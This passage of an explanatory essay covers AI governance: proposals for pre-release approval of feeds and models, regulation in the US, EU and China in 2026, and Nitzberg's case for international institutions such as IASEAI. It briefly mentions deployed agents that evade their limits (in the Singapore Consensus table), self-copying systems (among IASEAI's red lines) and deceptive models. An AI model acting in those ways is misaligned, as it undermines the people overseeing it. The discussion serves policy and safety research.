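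Harm that spreads between users is a more serious problem for the *WIRED* proposal. If a feed makes politics nastier by changing what everyone posts, a trial in which 1,000 people use the new feed and millions use the old one will miss most of the effect. The simulation in step three is supposed to cover this, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about how people influence one another, which is the question in dispute.

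A trial would also need to be large. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect like the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Measuring the same people before and after reduces that number, but a feed that did this much harm would probably still pass a trial of a few hundred people.

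A drug trial also has an agreed outcome, such as survival, whereas the outcome for preference shift is contested because a reader's preferences change during the trial, and the result could be judged by either the old preferences or the new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, compared eight ways of handling this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Each either permitted influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the system could do little. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by testing for specific harms, such as deception or worsening anxiety, that hardly anyone would endorse before or after the trial.

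In the United States, approval before release also faces a constitutional obstacle. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. A government office that approved feeds in advance would look a lot like a licensing system for the press. However, the majority did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour, the type Groth, Nitzberg and Russell had in mind.

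Approval is expensive, and large firms can afford it more easily than small ones. Large firms also employ most of the people who know how to evaluate their models, so an agency may end up depending on the companies it licenses. Requiring approval only for systems above a certain reach or computing power would spare small firms, but only money and staff can reduce the agency's dependence.

### Where approval stands in December 2026

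No US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that a June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

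The administration has since added deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord behind these promises is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

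Congress is considering stronger measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

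Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is closest to what Nitzberg has advocated, because it would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into effect. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies may already find the voluntary review difficult to refuse.

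Whether the government could run such a system is uncertain. The small federal centre that assesses new models was far from the well-staffed, independent agency that the FDA comparison suggests. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). State laws don't fill the gap. Those in California, New York and Illinois have focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains.

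The European Union has binding powers over these models but does not generally require companies to get approval before releasing them. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model crosses a threshold of training computation, and must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

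For feeds, the more relevant European law is the Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to elections, public debate and mental health every year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also pay for independent audits and offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. The law has the trigger and the early assessment in the *WIRED* plan, but the company does the assessment itself and no regulator has to approve the result.

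China comes closer in practice to requiring approval before release. Since 2023 it has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The same rules require content to reflect "core socialist values", so officials can use the review to control political speech as well as to prevent harm.

The American bills take up the licensing half of Nitzberg's proposal but mostly do not address the 2019 complaint. They apply to advanced models, so they would probably not cover the ranking system behind a social media feed, however many people it reached.

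## Why he wants international institutions for AI

A national regulator like the one Nitzberg proposed in *WIRED* can keep a product out of its own country, but it can do little about a model that a foreign company releases elsewhere. He had addressed this problem before the *WIRED* article, and his answer has changed over time.

### From a charter to interoperability

In August 2017, a year before *Solomon's Code* came out, Groth, Nitzberg and the business professor Mark Esposito previewed the thinking behind its governance proposal in *A Magna Carta for Inclusivity and Fairness in the Global AI Economy*, which adapted material from the book. The three again called for a "digital Magna Carta" in *Rules for Robots*, this time to protect freedom, inclusion and growth.

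In October 2018 the United Nations University published *A New Charter of Rights for the Global AI Revolution*, a further version by Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2018). Groth and colleagues wrote that the greatest risk was that AI would gradually and often invisibly take over people's individual and collective decisions. A manager who starts by using a program to sort job applications may, a year later, interview only the people it ranks highest, without ever having decided to let the program choose.

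Magna Carta is a less encouraging precedent than it sounds. King John accepted it in 1215 because rebel barons held London, and its text allowed a council of 25 barons to seize his castles if he broke it. The pope still annulled it within about ten weeks, and civil war followed. It gained lasting force only because later kings reissued it, partly in return for taxes. A charter for AI would likewise need somebody with leverage over the most powerful states and companies, and it is unclear who that would be.

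Nitzberg was more cautious by 2022, when he and John Zysman, a Berkeley political scientist, published *Algorithms, data, and platforms* in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. They define AI broadly, as advanced computing that matches human cognitive ability at some task, and compare it to electricity. They argue that policymakers can't govern AI in isolation, because it belongs to a larger "toolbox" that includes algorithms, data and processing power.

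They separate algorithms, data and platforms because each causes different trouble. For example, a shopping site might use AI to set each customer's prices. The algorithm may charge people in poor districts more, which a regulator could discover by testing it. Testing won't show whether the firm may use customers' location records at all, which is a question about data. Even if the prices are fair and the data use is lawful, small shops that depend on the site must accept its terms, and that is a problem of platform power.

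The article emphasizes the dominant platform firms, which drive the development of AI and, where no law applies, set the working rules for data and algorithms. Those rules can move the line between public and private. According to the journal's summary, Nitzberg and Zysman (2023) recommend two complementary sets of rules. One would apply to individual sectors, since errors in medicine and in music recommendation have very different consequences, and the other would apply across the whole economy.

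Nitzberg and Zysman's international conclusion is far more modest than a Magna Carta. They think a global debate is unlikely to get beyond statements of ethics, because governments see AI as critical to national success. They propose interoperability, in which countries with different political and economic systems keep different rules but make them work together. Canada and Japan, for example, might set different limits on medical AI and still accept the results of each other's safety tests. This argument is a serious objection to the 2018 charter, which Nitzberg co-wrote.

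In an earlier paper for the Wilson Center, Zysman and Nitzberg also advised policymakers to focus on narrow AI, systems built for well-defined tasks, rather than on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at every kind of task. They named biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the distribution of AI's benefits as the pressing problems. They qualified this advice with "at least for now", and the association Nitzberg went on to run has put AGI near the top of its agenda.

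### What IASEAI has done

Russell usually speaks for IASEAI in public. He set out the year's programme at its first question-and-answer webinar, in January 2026. Stellar Moments' summary of the session, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), quotes him throughout and mentions Nitzberg only as interim executive director. Nitzberg's own case for international institutions therefore appears mainly in the texts he co-wrote.

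The association held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025, at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It timed the conference to precede the AI Action Summit, a meeting of heads of government in the same city. Speakers included the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that companies' interests diverge from society's and that one firm would probably dominate if AI advanced quickly, according to the computer scientist Alistair Knott's notes in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*.

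The conference closed with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* lists points such as recognizing how significant recent advances are, preventing AI-driven disruption to institutions and society, and increasing publicly funded research. The call also recommends global cooperation and binding safety standards. Public funding matters because a researcher on a public grant has less to lose by publishing an unwelcome result. Binding standards would change the most, but a civil-society group has the least power to bring them about.

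The governments that met days later took up little of this. Fifty-eight countries signed a summit statement that, by Knott's account, contained nothing concrete about AI risks and left out the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could kill the industry. Britain's objection was closer to IASEAI's position. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided hard questions about national security.

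A year later, the second conference drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO House in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. Participants discussed large-scale automated manipulation, the move from chatbots to autonomous agents, and synthetic images and video that make evidence harder to trust. They also considered independent bodies that would verify companies' safety claims, though such schemes remain voluntary.

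The association runs on volunteers and refuses corporate gifts. From about 50 proposals its Council chose a shorter list of policy goals for 2026, according to Stellar Moments:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine
- privacy for conversations with AI
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons
- "red lines", such as a ban on systems that copy themselves or advise on bioweapons, with proof of compliance before deployment
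- rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent on them

The Council is considering binding members to a principle on weapons, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions. A professional body can adopt such a rule without waiting for any government. The association is also seeking a formal link with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and accreditation at the UN and UNESCO, which would give it access to the meetings where officials draft standards.

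### The Singapore Consensus

Nitzberg also contributed to the April 2025 conference that produced *The Singapore Consensus*. Its contributors divided safety research into three areas:

| Area | Question for researchers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | How dangerous is a system? | Testing whether a model gives useful help to someone making a weapon |
| Development | How can engineers build a system that is trustworthy from the start? | Specifying what users want and training a model to pursue it |
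| Control | How can people watch a system in use and step in? | Detecting that a deployed agent has begun to evade its limits |

They called this defence in depth, meaning that each layer should catch some of the failures that the others miss. CHAI's work on assistance games belongs mostly to the development layer, and an off switch belongs mostly to the control layer. Researchers could support the scheme without agreeing on which layer matters most, which probably made it easier for people from rival countries to sign.

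Governments had already begun to organise some of this work. In a November 2024 mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described its members as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. Such institutes can compare test methods without first agreeing on what the law should be. Knott noted that, at a workshop during the Paris summit, the institutes' staff were still debating whether to be friendly or adversarial towards the big AI companies.

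### The case for acting together

Russell's simplest argument is that a few countries develop most AI while its harms cross borders. He made it while speaking for IASEAI at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Someone in Kenya can lose money to a fraud run with an American model, and Kenya has little legal power over the developer.

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together researchers from China and the West, reached a similar conclusion through economics. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for global governance because the risks are global. A public good is something people can benefit from without paying for it and without leaving less for others. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every country can use it to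 become safer, so each has reason to let another pay for the research. Sharing has limits, however, because some safety research also makes models more useful, and a detailed test for bioweapons knowledge could teach someone how to make a weapon.

The third argument is competition. A company or country that spends six months on testing may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah acknowledged this pressure at the Vatican in May 2026, when he spoke of "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", according to Fortune (2026). The physicist Max Tegmark told the first IASEAI conference that the United States and China were in a "suicide race" towards AGI, and that cooperating to stop it was in each country's own interest.

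Whether Tegmark is right depends on how likely governments think disaster is. Suppose two countries each choose to be careful or to rush. If both are careful, each gains 3. A country that rushes alone gains 5 and its rival gains nothing, while if both rush, each gains 2. Whenever anyone rushes there is also a probability p of a disaster that costs both countries 20 in place of any gain. One country's expected results are then:

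| Its choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | −20p |
| Rush | 5 − 25p | 2 − 22p |

Against a careful rival, rushing is the better choice only if 5 − 25p is more than 3, so the danger, p, must be below 8%. A government that believes it is below 8% will be tempted to break any agreement, and only penalties will keep it from doing so. If both governments put the danger above 8%, neither gains by breaking the agreement first. But each would still rush if it expected the other to, so they need inspectors more than penalties.

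The figures are invented, but the distinction between the two situations matters for designing an institution. It also makes the Singapore research useful in diplomacy, because better evidence about the danger could change which situation governments believe they are in. That evidence might also lower their estimates of the danger and make agreement harder.

### Whether anyone can bind the leading states

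Neither the US nor China has shown much willingness to slow AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and former Irish president Mary Robinson, among others, signed an open letter asking for an international agreement on red lines. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* judged it unlikely that either country would pause to implement them.

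One reply is that an international body can be effective without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, cannot fine governments, but it reviews each country's controls and publicly lists the countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. A similar body for AI could review national safety regimes, and its members could restrict imports of models from countries that failed. But the Task Force owes much of its power to American support and the importance of the dollar. An AI body would also need American support, and the United States is one of the countries most in need of restraint.

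Governments can also regulate foreign AI companies by setting conditions for access to their markets. The EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, regardless of the US government's position on international rules. This approach covers products on sale, but not military systems or models that a company uses only internally.

Russell's own proposal is to put the checks into hardware. He argued in the January webinar that anyone can copy software for nothing and publish it anonymously, but making advanced chips takes enormous investment and tens of thousands of engineers. His chips would not run a program unless it came with a proof that it had certain safety properties, so no central authority would have to approve each program. He says the hardware and security specialists he has consulted are reasonably optimistic. The chips would make an international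 agreement easier to enforce, but governments would still have to agree on which properties to require, and China and the United States would each have to trust chips that the other had made.

The United States also sent no meaningful delegation to the association's own 2026 conference, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*. IASEAI can't negotiate treaties, so no deal collapsed as a result, and Americans such as Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy spoke there as individuals. Still, the absence fits a pattern of limited attendance from outside the AI safety community. An attendee from an American advocacy group wrote in Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the first conference had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* found the businesses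 that buy AI "conspicuously absent", though these customers could demand safer products without any new law. To change what governments and companies do, the association needs more of them at its conferences.

Critics can also say that IASEAI tries to cover too much. The 2025 programme ranged from the control of AGI to algorithmic bias and energy use. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, a single panel in 2026 included political bias in language models, AI-generated video and a proposal to make human amplification the main goal of AI research.

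The government summits show how a widening agenda can push safety aside. Between the Bletchley summit in 2023 and India's in February 2026, the emphasis moved from safety to spreading the use of AI and promoting development. Attendance grew from about 100 people at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in India, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the Indian meeting as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

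In their article, Nitzberg and Zysman defend a broad scope because a body that governs algorithms but ignores data and platforms will miss much of the problem. A broad scope also brings in members from poorer countries, who may care more about jobs and languages than about AGI. This case is stronger for an association than for a treaty. An association's members can work on child protection and autonomous weapons in separate committees, but a treaty that covers both gives every government more reasons to refuse.

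### Rival initiatives in December 2026

The United Nations has a forum where governments discuss AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the UN must lead and that the forum should be inclusive and aim at action. The UN's near-universal membership is the best argument for it to lead, but it also tends to make agreement slow.

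China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries in 2026, which emphasises the Global South and multilateral decisions, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. The same article describes the American approach as relying on executive power and corporate blueprints, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

With the field divided this way, the interoperability that Nitzberg and Zysman proposed in 2022 looks more attainable than the 2018 charter. Sharing alerts about serious incidents would be a sensible place to start. If a diagnostic model fails dangerously in a French hospital, a Chinese hospital using a similar model would want to know, and the two governments could share the warning without agreeing on free speech or state power.
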